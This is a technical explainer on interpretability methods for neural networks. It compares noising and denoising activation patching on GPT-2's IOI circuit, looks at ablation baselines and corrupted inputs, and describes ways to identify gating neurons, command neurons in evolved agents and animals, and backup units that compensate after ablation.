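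Head 9.9, a name mover in the IOI circuit, shows how large the term can be. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on 1,000 prompt pairs. Each corrupted prompt kept the sentence template but used three new names, none of them repeated. Restoring head 9.9 on the corrupted prompts raised the logit difference by 2.575, more than any other head did. The interaction was −2.281, so the noising score was

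2.575 − 2.281 = 0.294.

This moves the head from 1st place to 12th. The head contributes strongly when little else in the model points to the right name, but removing it from the clean run has little effect.

### What makes the interaction large or small

Suppose the stream is a single number that is 0 on the corrupted input, and the unit and its bypass each add 1 to it on the clean input. The interaction then depends on how the later computation responds to the sum.

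| Later computation | Neither clean | One clean | Both clean | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes the sum on unchanged | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Rises with the sum but levels off at 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Stays at 0 until the sum exceeds 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

When the response is linear, the two contributions add without interacting. A response that levels off produces the OR pattern, and a response with a threshold produces the AND pattern.

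For a real stream, which is a vector, Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that

INT = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B.

The vector δ_M is the change in the unit's output between the two inputs, and δ_B is the change in its bypass. H̄ is the matrix of second derivatives of performance with respect to the stream, averaged over the region between the four runs. It measures curvature, or how quickly the effect of a small change varies as other changes accumulate. The interaction can't exceed the length of δ_M times the length of δ_B times the greatest curvature in that region. It is zero if either the unit's output or the bypass stays the same, or if their effects add.

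As a check, they gradually moved the patched activity of six heads from its clean value to its corrupted value. The interaction grew roughly in proportion to the distance moved, and was negative for head 9.9 and positive for the S-inhibition head 8.6. A unit's scores also shrink when its own activity changes less. Whether noising and denoising give the same ranking therefore depends mostly on how far the bypass moves and how curved the later computation is.

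Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the two rankings with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the orders are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated.

| Task | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Subject–verb agreement (one word changes between singular and plural) | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| IOI, with the two names swapped | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Gender bias | GPT-2 small | 0.603 |
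| Greater-than (complete a date range with a later year) | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
| IOI, with all names replaced | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| IOI, with all names replaced | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The two IOI rows for GPT-2 small are the most informative comparison because only the corrupted prompts differ. Similarity between prompts explains the results less completely across tasks. Vaidvanathan and colleagues use it to explain why the two scores nearly coincided in Vig and colleagues' 2020 study on sentences differing in one pronoun. But on the gender-bias task they took from that study, the rank correlation is only 0.603. Rank correlation also counts every head equally. Many heads score near zero, and tiny differences can reorder them, so a low correlation doesn't by itself imply large interactions among the heads that matter.

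### Benchmarks with almost no interaction

Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on transformers made with Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into transformer weights. They know the program, so they also know the correct circuit. Vaidvanathan and colleagues examined all 129 Tracr programs in the repository of InterpBench, a benchmark for such methods. In 99 programs, the interaction was below 0.00001 for every unit and every pair of inputs. In the other 30, it was still zero in nearly half the cases where patching a unit changed the output.

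Tracr stores each variable of the program in its own part of the residual stream, and each operation reads only the variables it uses. An interaction can arise only if one operation uses both the patched unit's output and something else that differs between the inputs, for example when it compares two counts. In an ordinary trained transformer, later units read the whole stream.

For the 99 programs, noising and denoising give each unit the same score. A benchmark made of them therefore can't show whether a method handles backups or units that depend on others. A method that ranks units by either score could do well on this benchmark and still misrank the heads of GPT-2. Reporting results separately for the 30 programs with some interaction would make the benchmark more informative, although these programs have less interaction than the IOI circuit seems to have.

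### Why neither score is the correct one

Although noising hides the importance of head 9.9, the rest of the IOI circuit shows that denoising is not the better measure overall.

| Head | Role | Denoising score | Interaction | Noising score | Denoising rank | Noising rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.575 | −2.281 | 0.294 | 1 | 12 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.085 | −1.558 | −0.473 | 2 | 142 |
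| 10.0 | Name mover | 0.821 | −0.443 | 0.378 | 3 | 10 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.481 | −0.368 | 0.113 | 4 | 20 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.076 | −0.100 | −0.024 | 12 | 128 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition | −0.021 | 1.236 | 1.214 | 133 | 1 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.062 | 1.082 | 19 | 2 |
| 3.0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 63 | 5 |
| 4.11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | 0.451 | 62 | 7 |
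| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −1.614 | 0.365 | −1.249 | 144 | 144 |

Noising ranks the name movers and the backup heads that resemble them too low. The four backups that behave like name movers rank between 4th and 12th under denoising but between 15th and 128th under noising. Head 9.6 changes even more than head 9.9, from the second most helpful head under denoising to the third most harmful under noising.

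Denoising misses most of the heads that detect the repeated name. Noising places all nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads in the top 26, which is the size of the circuit. Denoising places only head 5.5 there, and it ranks head 8.6, the most important head under noising, 133rd. These heads work by steering other heads. The corrupted prompts have no repeated name, so the rest of the circuit can't use the restored signal. They also don't contain "Mary" or "John", so a name mover couldn't copy either name even if it were steered correctly.

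A study that uses only one test can therefore seem to confirm the circuit while missing much of it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) ran denoising on 30 prompt pairs, found heads 9.9, 9.6 and 10.0 at the top and head 10.7 with a negative effect, and concluded that patching had recovered the known circuit. The measurement looks sound, since the same three heads lead the denoising ranking above, but under noising they would have ranked 12th, 142nd and 10th.

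The scores averaged in the table also vary widely between prompts. For 22 of the circuit's 26 heads, the standard deviation of the denoising score across prompt pairs is greater than the absolute value of its average. The averages are precise because they cover 1,000 pairs, but they poorly predict a head's score on any one sentence.

### The value that replaces the unit's output

Zero and mean ablation use a fixed value that doesn't come from a corrupted run, so there is nothing to restore and no denoising score to calculate. As Vaidvanathan and colleagues point out, no input produces the average activity, and the interaction between the unit and the bypass is undefined.

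Replacing a unit's output with zero has nearly the same effect as replacing it with its mean when that mean is already close to zero. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most responsive to each of a range of grammatical phenomena. In Llama, Falcon, Phi, DeepSeek and Mistral models, where average activities were around 0.0001 or less, the accuracy losses under the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999. The correlation fell to 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where many averages are well away from zero. Results from GPT-2, including those on the IOI circuit, therefore need checking with both methods more than most.

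Tests on large groups of units are often less sensitive to the choice of ablation method. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, ablated the circuits for six tasks in five models. The accuracy losses under zero and mean ablation correlated at 0.97 for circuits made of heads and MLPs, and at 0.86 or 0.80 for circuits made of single neurons, depending on how they selected the neurons. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, replaced the activity of the top 0.1% of neurons for one task with their activity on an alternative input. Accuracy fell by 25.9% on other tasks of the same kind, such as other reasoning about physical objects, but by only 2.5% on tasks of a different kind. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results, and the tenfold difference is large enough that the method could change the numbers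 without changing the conclusion.

Finer comparisons are more fragile. *Thinking Sparks!* used zero ablation partly because mean ablation often barely distinguished between groups of heads. In *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026), a study of adapting models to languages with little training data, keeping only a selected set of heads gave more variable results when zeros replaced all the others. Keeping only one comparison set in a Llama model preserved much of the accuracy, but removing that set did far less harm than removing the proposed circuit. The paper suggests that other heads may be redundant with the set, or that zeroing them may remove interference.

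The replacement value can also change which analysis method looks best. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) compared methods for ranking the parts of a model. Several gradient-based methods, which estimate a part's effect from how sensitive the output is to small changes, performed well when the test replaced the remaining parts with activity from another input, but much worse when it set those parts to zero. The two tests also have different minimum scores. On some of the tasks, zeroing every part left accuracy near 0.5, which is chance level for two possible answers. Replacing every part with activity from the other input brought accuracy to about 0 because that activity supported the wrong answer.

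According to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Chan and colleagues argue for using activity from another input because zeros and averages push the model too far from states it could actually reach. The unit does produce this activity, but the combined state may still be unnatural, because in both mixed runs the unit reflects one input and its bypass reflects the other.

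*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how natural values can combine into an unnatural state, using two neurons whose natural joint activity fills a circle of radius 1. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Taking the first neuron's value from one state and the second neuron's value from the other gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues also found unnatural states after three common kinds of intervention in trained networks. They consider such a state harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference, but misleading if it activates a pathway that normal inputs don't use, because a unit can then appear to restore the right behaviour through that pathway.

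### The input used for comparison

The choice of corrupted input determines which differences patching can reveal. Heimersheim and Nanda describe several options for the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Changing the second "John" to "Mary" changes the correct answer from "Mary" to "John", so patching can trace the indirect object's name and position. Changing the second "John" to "Alice" removes the repeated name, so patching also reveals the units that detect repetition. Replacing all three names with different ones reveals every unit relevant to the task.

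The choice of altered input affects which heads seem to belong to the circuit. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues swapped the two names, noising and denoising nearly agreed, but noising left all four induction heads out of the top 26. One of them, head 5.5, ranks second when all the names change. Both versions of the swapped pair repeat a name, so heads that detect repetition probably contribute less to the difference. Using similar inputs reduces the interaction, but it can do so by hiding the units that interact.

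Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that when researchers corrupt a prompt with slightly too little random noise, the model can still recover the right answer. When they instead corrupt it by swapping names, the corrupted run strongly favours the wrong name. In denoising, a patch that merely damages the model then weakens that preference and raises the logit difference. Checking the two names' logits separately shows whether the right name's logit rose.

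Changing the inputs can change the list of important parts even when the model works the same way. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for one copying task from five Pythia language models, using words from different frequency ranges. The circuits had different connections, but circuits found with one frequency range largely worked on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most frequency ranges recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. When several connections can do the same job, small differences in the input can determine which ones a search keeps. A change in the list is therefore a reason to test each circuit on the other inputs before concluding that the model has two mechanisms.

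### Which test to use for which question

| Question | Test | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the model need this unit on inputs like these? | Noising | Misses units that others can replace |
| Is this unit's activity enough to bring back the answer? | Denoising | Misses units that need others, and credits late units with earlier work |
| Does the unit's score depend on the rest of the network? | Both, and the difference between them | Doesn't identify the other units involved |
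| Which units handle one particular piece of information? | Replacement from an input that differs only in that piece | Misses anything the two inputs share |
| Does it matter that the unit's output varies? | Mean ablation | Misses a constant contribution |
| What happens if an engineer deletes the unit? | Zero ablation, or whatever value the deletion leaves behind | Includes harm from an unfamiliar value |
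| Does a proposed circuit contain everything the task needs? | Noising everything outside it, on inputs that vary every relevant property | Missing helpful and harmful units can cancel out |

For a first search, Heimersheim and Nanda recommend pairs of inputs that differ in only one respect, which makes it clearer what each unit responds to. Such pairs also make denoising more sensitive and noising less sensitive, which helps because denoising tends to find too little and noising too much. To confirm a finished circuit, they recommend a wide range of inputs.

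Using both tests takes about twice as many runs as using one. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, noising takes 146 runs per prompt pair (two unaltered and one for each head), and adding denoising brings the total to 290. If the two scores agree for a unit, its importance doesn't depend on which of the two inputs the rest of the model is processing. If they disagree, a single ranking will mislead, and what to test next depends on the sign of the difference. A negative interaction is a reason to ablate the unit together with others that might replace it, and a positive one is a reason to look for the units it works through.

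## How to recognise a unit that gates or modulates others

A gate can score as highly under ablation as a unit that performs the computation itself. To tell them apart, a researcher has to set the unit's state directly and then measure the other units again. Small evolved networks are convenient for this because researchers can hold any neuron in any state and score the resulting behaviour in several ways.

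### A neuron that switches between two behaviours

Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (2001), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, evolved simulated agents that search for food on a walled grid of 30 by 30 cells. The grid holds 250 poison items, scattered everywhere, and 30 food items, all in a zone of about 10 by 10 cells in the south-west corner. An agent starts in a random place and has 150 steps. On each step it can move forward, turn 90 degrees or eat, but it can't eat and move on the same step. Its score is

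fitness = (food eaten − poison eaten) / 30,

so an agent that eats all the food and no poison scores 1.

The agent senses only its own cell and the three cells ahead. Four sensors register walls and items but don't distinguish food from poison. A fifth sensor distinguishes them, but only when the item is directly under the agent, and otherwise gives a random signal. Some agents also have a position sensor that gives their coordinates but not the direction they face.

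A network of 15 to 50 neurons controls each agent. All the neurons except the sensory ones are on or off. Four of these on-off neurons drive the motors, and the rest are interneurons, which lie between the sensory and motor neurons. The network is recurrent, meaning that the motor neurons and interneurons all feed one another, so activity on one step can affect the next.

Each population of 100 agents began with random connection strengths. In every generation, the program picked pairs of parents with probability proportional to their fitness, mixed their connection strengths and randomly altered 2% of them. Runs lasted 10,000 to 30,000 generations. Average fitness started at about −0.05, and the best agent without a position sensor reached 0.42.

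The successful agents alternated between two behaviours. In exploration, an agent moves in straight lines, ignores items to its sides and turns at walls. In grazing, it turns towards items on either side and stays within a small area. In both modes, it eats any food it steps on. Aharonov-Barki and colleagues clamped neurons on or off and found one whose state selected the behaviour, wherever the agent was. They called this neuron a command neuron. The table gives averages over 2,000 runs for one agent of each type.

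| Agent | Command neuron | Steps to reach the food zone | Steps to return after leaving it | Turns towards items at the side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position sensor | Free | 55.7 | 24.2 | 22.5% |
| No position sensor | Clamped active | 53.5 | 93.7 | 17.1% |
| No position sensor | Clamped silent | 113.8 | 15.2 | 30.1% |
| Position sensor | Free | 45.4 | 13.5 | 23.0% |
| Position sensor | Clamped active | 44.0 | 53.5 | 4.9% |
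| Position sensor | Clamped silent | 105.2 | 12.5 | 37.7% |

With the neuron clamped active, the agents explored. They found the food zone about as quickly as usual but took nearly four times as long to return after leaving it. Clamping the neuron silent made them graze instead, and they returned quickly but took at least twice as long to first find the zone.

Fitness alone would not separate these two states, because agents without a position sensor have a fitness near zero whether they always move in straight lines or always examine every item. Silencing the neuron without looking at the separate behaviours would also mislead. Exploration disappears, so the neuron would seem to produce exploration, when in fact it switches the agent between exploration when active and grazing when silent.

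Ablation therefore shows that the behaviour depends on the neuron, but not that the neuron performs it. These agents could still tell food from poison after any manipulation of the interneurons, including the command neuron. That ability relies on direct connections from sensory to motor neurons, which appeared early in evolution.

### What sets the neuron's state

The command neuron had the same role in both types of agent, but different information drove it. In agents with a position sensor, it was usually active outside the food zone and silent inside it. In agents without one, it was also silent inside the zone and became more active farther from it, so maps of its average activity looked similar for both types.

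Aharonov-Barki and colleagues tested whether the neuron's activity depended on location or food by moving the food zone to the middle of the northern wall. In agents with a position sensor, the neuron's activity map did not move. These agents still switched to grazing in the south-west corner, and their fitness fell to nearly zero. In agents without a position sensor, the map moved with the food and the agents performed normally. In a second test, with two food zones, agents without a position sensor grazed in one zone until food became scarce, then moved to the other. Agents with a position sensor grazed only in the original corner.

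In agents without a position sensor, the neuron's state depends on the time since the last meal. Eating silences it. On each later step, noisy input from the rest of the network may switch it back on, and a strong connection to itself then keeps it active until the next meal. Its silent periods averaged 4.74 steps. The noise comes partly from the random arrangement of poison, so removing all the poison distorted the neuron's memory of the last meal and lowered performance by 10%.

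To check this explanation, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues replaced the neuron's activity with a random rule and left the rest of the network running. The rule silenced the neuron after each meal, then at each step switched it back on with one of two probabilities, depending on whether the agent sensed a wall. The best pair of probabilities gave a fitness of 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved agent. The rule therefore captures most of what the neuron's timing contributes. Clamping could not have shown this, because it cuts the neuron off from whatever normally drives it.

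### How a gate hides the units around it

In one agent without a position sensor, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues held each interneuron at its average activity, one at a time. Fitness fell significantly only when they held the command neuron. But the other interneurons supplied a steady background input to the motor neurons, and their combined fluctuations switched the command neuron back on after a meal. Holding one of them at its average preserves its steady input and removes only its share of the fluctuations. The command neuron therefore appeared solely responsible for a memory that it produced jointly with the others.

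When active, the command neuron simply adds a fixed amount to each motor neuron's input. This can still gate a sensor's effect, because a motor neuron fires only when its total input passes a threshold. Suppose a left-turn neuron fires when its input is above 0. An item on the left adds 2, the steady background adds −1, and the command neuron adds −2 when active.

| Command neuron | Input without an item | Input with an item | Effect of the item |
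|---|---|---|---|
| Silent | −1 (no turn) | +1 (turn) | Causes a turn |
| Active | −3 (no turn) | −1 (no turn) | None |

The item adds 2 in both states but changes the behaviour in only one. These numbers are invented to illustrate how the same sensory and motor neurons can support both grazing and exploration.

*What Neuroevolution Can Tell Us About Biological Evolution?*, a textbook chapter, describes evolved networks in which a modulatory neuron's output multiplies the changes in other neurons' connection strengths, so those connections do not change when its output is zero. The networks controlled agents in mazes where the location of the larger reward sometimes moved. In a maze with one turn, networks with modulatory neurons did about as well as networks that could change their connections without them, but in a maze with two turns, they did significantly better. Because this kind of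 modulator affects learning, an ablation scored on a single trial could miss its effect.

### A test sequence

The following tests distinguish a gate or modulator from a unit that does the work itself:

1. **Clamp the candidate on and off.** Use several situations, including some in which it would normally be in the opposite state.
2. **Score each behaviour separately.** An overall score can fall for opposite reasons in the two states.
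3. **Measure the other units in both states.** Ablate each of them with the candidate clamped on, then again with it clamped off.
4. **Remove the units whose effects changed.** Then clamp the candidate on and off again to see whether it still has any effect.

Let E(j | on) be the loss from ablating unit j while the candidate unit is on, and E(j | off) the loss while it is off. If the two are equal, there is no evidence that the candidate controls j. If only one is zero, the candidate gates j. If both are nonzero but differ in size or sign, the candidate modulates j.

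For the last test, calculate

D = v(candidate on, controlled units ablated) − v(candidate off, controlled units ablated).

If D is zero, the candidate affects performance only through the units the researcher removed. Otherwise, it also contributes in some other way.

In the G–A–B network, the gating appears only when B is ablated, because B otherwise compensates for A. The other units therefore need to be tested in groups when redundancy is likely. When both A and B are ablated, clamping G has no effect, and D is 0.

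These measurements don't show which unit controls which, because an interaction has the same value whichever unit is ablated first. In the same network with B ablated, they fit A gating G as well as they fit G gating A.

Other evidence is needed to tell which unit modulates the other. In a network without feedback, a later unit can't influence an earlier one during the same pass. In a recurrent network, it can help to swap the candidate unit's activity between two inputs that need the same behaviour but differ in detail. For example, a grazing agent might have an item on its left in one case and on its right in the other. Swapping the activity of a pure gate changes nothing, because the gate is in the same state in both cases, whereas swapping the activity of a unit that carries the item's position makes the agent turn the wrong way.

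One sign that a unit selects among others is that some of them matter only when it is on and others only when it is off. The number of units it affects is weaker evidence. For example, losing a yeast gene that every repair pathway needs changes the effects of many other genes, but that gene doesn't select among the pathways.

Testing one head of GPT-2 small against the other 143 takes 288 runs per input, because each of the two clamped states needs an unaltered run and 143 ablations. The last test adds two more runs. Repeating this for every head on many inputs takes too much computation, so researchers need a way to choose candidates. A unit whose noising score is much higher than its denoising score is a reasonable candidate, because that difference indicates that the unit needs something else in the network.

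The evolved agents passed the first two tests directly. For the third, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues relied mainly on the connection strengths, from which they derived one simplified network for grazing and another for exploration. They call this a first approximation because it replaces the interneurons that drive the memory with a constant. The evidence that the neuron switches the behaviour is therefore stronger than the evidence about how the other units' effects change.

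### Command neurons in animals

Biologists used the term "command neuron" long before anyone evolved these agents. An early example came from the crayfish, which escapes by flipping its tail. Herberholz (2022), in *The giant escape neurons of crayfish*, recounts how C.A.G. Wiersma stimulated the animal's giant nerve fibres one at a time in 1938 and found that a single stimulus to any of them bent the tail. Cutting the nerve roots that carry the signal to the tail muscles stopped the response, so the giant fibres couldn't produce the movement by themselves.

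By the 1970s, authors were applying the term to almost any neuron whose stimulation evoked a response, whether or not it had that function in normal life. Kupfermann and Weiss (1978), in *The command neuron concept*, proposed a stricter definition: a command neuron is both necessary and sufficient for starting a given behaviour. They specified three tests:

- Record the neuron's activity while the animal receives a stimulus and responds with the behaviour.
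- Remove the neuron and show that the stimulus no longer evokes the response. This establishes necessity.
- Fire the neuron in its normal pattern and show that the complete behaviour follows. This establishes sufficiency.

An unnaturally strong signal may recruit units that the neuron doesn't normally affect. Requiring a normal firing pattern guards against this problem, which also affects clamping in artificial networks.

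Kupfermann and Weiss (1990) recall in *The Concept of the Concept of Command Neurons* that they became interested in the definition of a command neuron while studying the metacerebral cell, a giant neuron in the sea slug *Aplysia* that releases serotonin. Stimulating the cell never evoked a behaviour, so it failed the definition, although it had looked like an ideal command neuron because it connects to many other neurons and sends fibres to muscles. It altered activity already under way and had little or no effect unless other neurons were active, which makes it a modulator. Some other researchers reported that the corresponding cells in related species could evoke behaviour, and called them command neurons.

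The crayfish has a pair of lateral giant neurons, which respond to a sharp tap on the abdomen, and a pair of medial giants, which respond to threats from the front. Whether they are necessary depends on how narrowly one defines the behaviour, because they are needed for the fast escape but not for tail-flipping in general. Herberholz reports that crayfish can also flip their tails without the giant neurons. The giant neurons start a stereotyped flip about 4 milliseconds after a stimulus, while the other system takes about 200 milliseconds but allows more control over direction. When dragonfly nymphs attacked young crayfish, 44–50% of the flips driven by giant neurons led to escape, compared with 20% of the others.

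A command neuron can itself be gated. In crayfish, feeding suppresses the escape response driven by the lateral giant neurons. Krasne and Lee (1988) traced this suppression to the signals reaching these neurons in *Response-dedicated trigger neurons as control points for behavioral actions*, and found that the sensory and motor networks still worked normally. A researcher who tapped a feeding crayfish could therefore see no escape response, and ablating the lateral giants would make no difference, even though they control the response when the animal isn't feeding.

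The 1978 criterion doesn't fully distinguish neurons that control a behaviour from neurons that only take part in it. If a single chain of neurons ran from sensor to muscle, each neuron could be necessary for the response, and firing any of them could produce it. Kupfermann and Weiss list several critical commentaries from 1986, including one titled "Do K & W criteria define only command neurons?". They concede that their definition has problems but defend it as a clear way to test a neuron's role. The third test in the sequence above partly solves this problem, because a neuron that selects among behaviours changes which other neurons matter.

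### When a group shares command

Critics of the concept object that groups of neurons usually share command. Few neurons meet the strict criterion, according to *The functional organization of descending sensory-motor pathways in Drosophila* (2018). Even the fruit fly's giant fibres, which trigger an escape jump, are necessary only for a fast form of take-off, and the result depends on when they fire relative to other neurons. Similarly, when the food zone was in the middle of the grid, the evolved agents still switched between distinct modes, but Aharonov-Barki and colleagues found no single neuron responsible.

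Kupfermann and Weiss allowed for shared control. They call a group of neurons a command system if the group as a whole is necessary and sufficient for a behaviour. A neuron in the group that evokes part of the behaviour is a command element, and one that evokes nothing alone but alters the effect of other members is a modulatory element.

*Pretectal neurons control hunting behaviour* (2019) applies this idea to zebrafish larvae. Activating a single neuron from one population could start hunting movements with no prey present, while destroying neurons of this population impaired natural hunting. The study describes the population as a command system, because individual neurons in larger nervous systems are often redundant and so unlikely to be necessary. Ablating one neuron at a time could therefore miss such a system. However, widening the group until it passes the test of necessity makes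 the claim less informative about any one member.

In *Descending networks transform command signals into population motor control*, Braun, Hurtak and colleagues (2024) tested what single command-like neurons in fruit flies can do without the group. They studied descending neurons, the roughly 1,300 cells that carry signals from a fly's brain to the nerve cord that controls its body. They used light to activate three small sets of these neurons, which drive forward walking, grooming of the antennae and backward walking. Each set also activated many other descending neurons. A wiring map of the brain showed direct connections from the three sets to 32, 23 and 14 others, respectively.

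They then removed the flies' heads, which is possible because headless flies can survive and move for hours. The light could still activate the chosen neurons' severed fibres in the body, but these fibres could no longer recruit other descending neurons in the brain.

| Neurons activated | Intact fly | Headless fly |
|---|---|---|
| Forward-walking set | Walks forward | Contracts its abdomen |
| Grooming set | Grooms its antennae | Moves its front legs towards the neck |
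| Backward-walking set | Walks backward | Walks backward |

The forward-walking and grooming neurons therefore need the brain to produce the full behaviour, presumably because they act through the descending neurons they recruit. The backward-walking neurons also recruit others but can produce backward walking without them. Feng, Sen and colleagues had already described them as an example of command-type control in *Distributed control of motor circuits for backward walking in Drosophila* (2020). The last test in the sequence matters because a unit can activate many others without depending on them for the behaviour. Braun and colleagues found the same pattern in nine further sets of neurons. Neurons with many connections to other descending neurons no longer produced their behaviour after decapitation, while those with few or none still produced simple movements.

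Decapitation removes much more than the recruited neurons, including the sensory organs of the head. Braun and colleagues tried silencing descending neurons with light instead, but this would have reached only some of them, and it made the flies groom. The activation also wasn't entirely natural, because stimulating the forward-walking neurons activated a small group of descending neurons that were inactive when flies walked forward spontaneously. Most of the other descending neurons behaved similarly in both cases.

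Yoshihara and Yoshihara (2018), in *“Necessary and sufficient” in biology is not necessarily necessary*, argue that biologists, especially neuroscientists, misuse the phrase "necessary and sufficient". In formal logic, it means that one thing is true exactly when another is. Experiments usually show only that, under particular conditions, removing a neuron prevented a behaviour and activating the neuron produced it. *The phrase “necessary and sufficient”* (EASE, 2018) reports that the Yoshiharas prefer "indispensable and inducing" in most cases. Anderson and Sternberg (2019), in *A myopic view of “necessity and sufficiency”*, reject the argument for abandoning the phrase.

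Researchers need to state the conditions under which a unit is sufficient for an effect. Stimulating a crayfish's giant fibre is sufficient for a tail-flip only if the motor nerves are intact. The Transmitter notes that some neuroscientists test sufficiency by restoring a missing component, while others activate a component more strongly than usual. A neuron can pass one test and fail the other.

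### Gates and modulators in language models

Some gates in language models are there by design. In a mixture-of-experts model, a small network called a router selects which of many MLP blocks, or "experts", process each token. The unselected experts have no effect on that token, so no ablation is needed to show that the router gates them. This gating doesn't establish whether choosing a particular expert also switches the model between recognisable behaviours. Models such as Llama also have gates inside their MLPs, where each neuron's output is the product of two values. Researchers usually ablate the product as one unit, so this gating doesn't show up as an interaction between units.

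For ordinary heads and neurons, gating has to be demonstrated. The S-inhibition heads of the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit come closest to completing the test sequence. When Wang and colleagues altered the output of these heads, the name-mover heads still copied a name, but the wrong one, so the S-inhibition heads influence which name those heads copy. They are not pure gates, because their output carries information about the particular sentence as well as turning other heads on or off.

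The pair measurements by Vaidvanathan and colleagues cover part of the third test, since ablating the S-inhibition head 8.6 halves the effect of head 10.7, a negative name mover. Head 8.6 is in an earlier layer, so it influences head 10.7 and not the reverse. This shows modulation but not an all-or-nothing gate, since half the effect remains. The other three S-inhibition heads were intact and may account for some of that remainder.

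When Aghilar and colleagues restored only head 8.6 of the circuit's 26 heads, performance barely improved. This result is consistent with a D near zero, meaning that head 8.6 has little or no effect without the heads it steers. But the ablations also removed the earlier heads that supply head 8.6 with information, so it may have had nothing useful to pass on.

The denoising test by Vaidvanathan and colleagues avoids that problem by inserting the head's normal output. The insertion also had almost no effect, although the corrupted sentence lacked the names the later heads needed to copy. Together, the two results make it unlikely that head 8.6 writes much of the answer itself. A more direct test would hold head 8.6 at its normal output on the original sentence and ablate only the later heads it influences.

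Neurons can also modulate the whole output by changing its scale. Stolfo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied "entropy neurons", which make the model more or less confident while hardly favouring any particular word. They occur in several models with up to 7 billion parameters. These neurons write to the residual stream in directions that the final conversion into logits almost ignores. However, the normalisation step before that conversion divides the whole stream by a measure of its size. Let x be the stream without the neuron, n the neuron's contribution, s the function that measures size, and W the matrix that converts the stream into logits. If W ignores n completely, then

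logits = W(x + n) / s(x + n) = Wx / s(x + n).

The neuron adds nothing to Wx, but it increases the divisor and so shrinks every logit by the same factor. For example, if only two words are possible and their logits differ by 2, the more likely word has a probability of 88%. Halving both logits reduces this to 73% without changing which word is more likely. A test that counts right answers would therefore not detect the neuron's effect.

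To check this mechanism, Stolfo and colleagues measured the effect of ablating a neuron, first with the normalisation free to respond and then with its scale held fixed. Fixing the scale blocked the proposed route and removed most of an entropy neuron's effect, which is direct evidence of modulation. The experiment shows that the neuron rescales the combined output, but not that it selects particular heads or switches the model to another behaviour.

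A large ablation effect alone is much weaker evidence of gating. The five mathematics heads in Llama-3.1-8B, for example, might carry out part of the calculation, supply information that later heads need, or control whether other heads contribute. Calling them gates would be only an inference until someone held the five heads in different states and measured whether the effects of other heads changed.

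The first-layer head in the table-prediction model from *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* is a slightly better candidate. Its ablation and restoration results don't match, which suggests that its importance depends on the state of the rest of the network. But it could still supply information rather than gate other units, and the two tests don't identify any unit whose effect it controls.

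## How to find backups and suppressors

A backup contributes little while the main units work, so a researcher who wants to find it has to make them fail. The procedure has three steps:

1. Ablate each of the other units alone and record the loss.
2. Ablate the suspected main units together and keep them off.
3. Ablate each of the other units again and record the additional loss.

If S is the set of main, or primary, units, the growth in the loss from another unit u is

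growth(u) = [L(S and u) − L(S)] − L(u).

Ablating a backup causes almost no loss before S is removed and a positive loss afterwards. In the G–A–B network, with A as the primary unit, the loss from ablating B is 0 before A is removed and 1 afterwards. The loss from ablating G is 1 in both cases, so G isn't a backup for A, even though it matters more than B in the intact network.

Growth is the pair interaction between u and S, with S treated as a single unit. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that growth equals the sum of all the interactions between u and members of S. With three primary units in S, the sum includes three pair interactions, three triplet interactions and one interaction among all four units. The procedure gives this total without measuring any of them separately.

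Researchers call this kind of compensation self-repair. Wang and colleagues found the backup name movers of the IOI circuit by first ablating the name movers. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described how later attention layers contribute more after an ablation, and called this the Hydra effect. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) calls Rushing and Nanda's 2024 study the most systematic up to then. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism. Part of it came from normalisation, and part from late MLP neurons that oppose an earlier head and do so less when that head is ablated.

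### Changed output or changed importance

The loss from ablating a unit can grow even if the unit's activity stays the same. Suppose A and B feed a later unit whose response levels off at 1, and either one alone can raise it to 1. B might be active all the time, or only when A fails.

| Type of backup | B's output, A intact | B's output, A ablated | Loss from ablating B, A intact | Loss from ablating B, A ablated | Loss from freezing B, A ablated |
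|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always active | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Switches on | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The growth is 1 in both cases, so the three steps don't distinguish the two kinds of backup, but a freezing test does. The researcher ablates A and clamps B at the output it had in the intact network. This has no effect on a backup that was always active, but it stops one that changes its output when A is ablated from compensating.

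The loss from ablating u once S is gone therefore has two parts:

L(S and u) − L(S) = loss from freezing u + value of u's original output without S.

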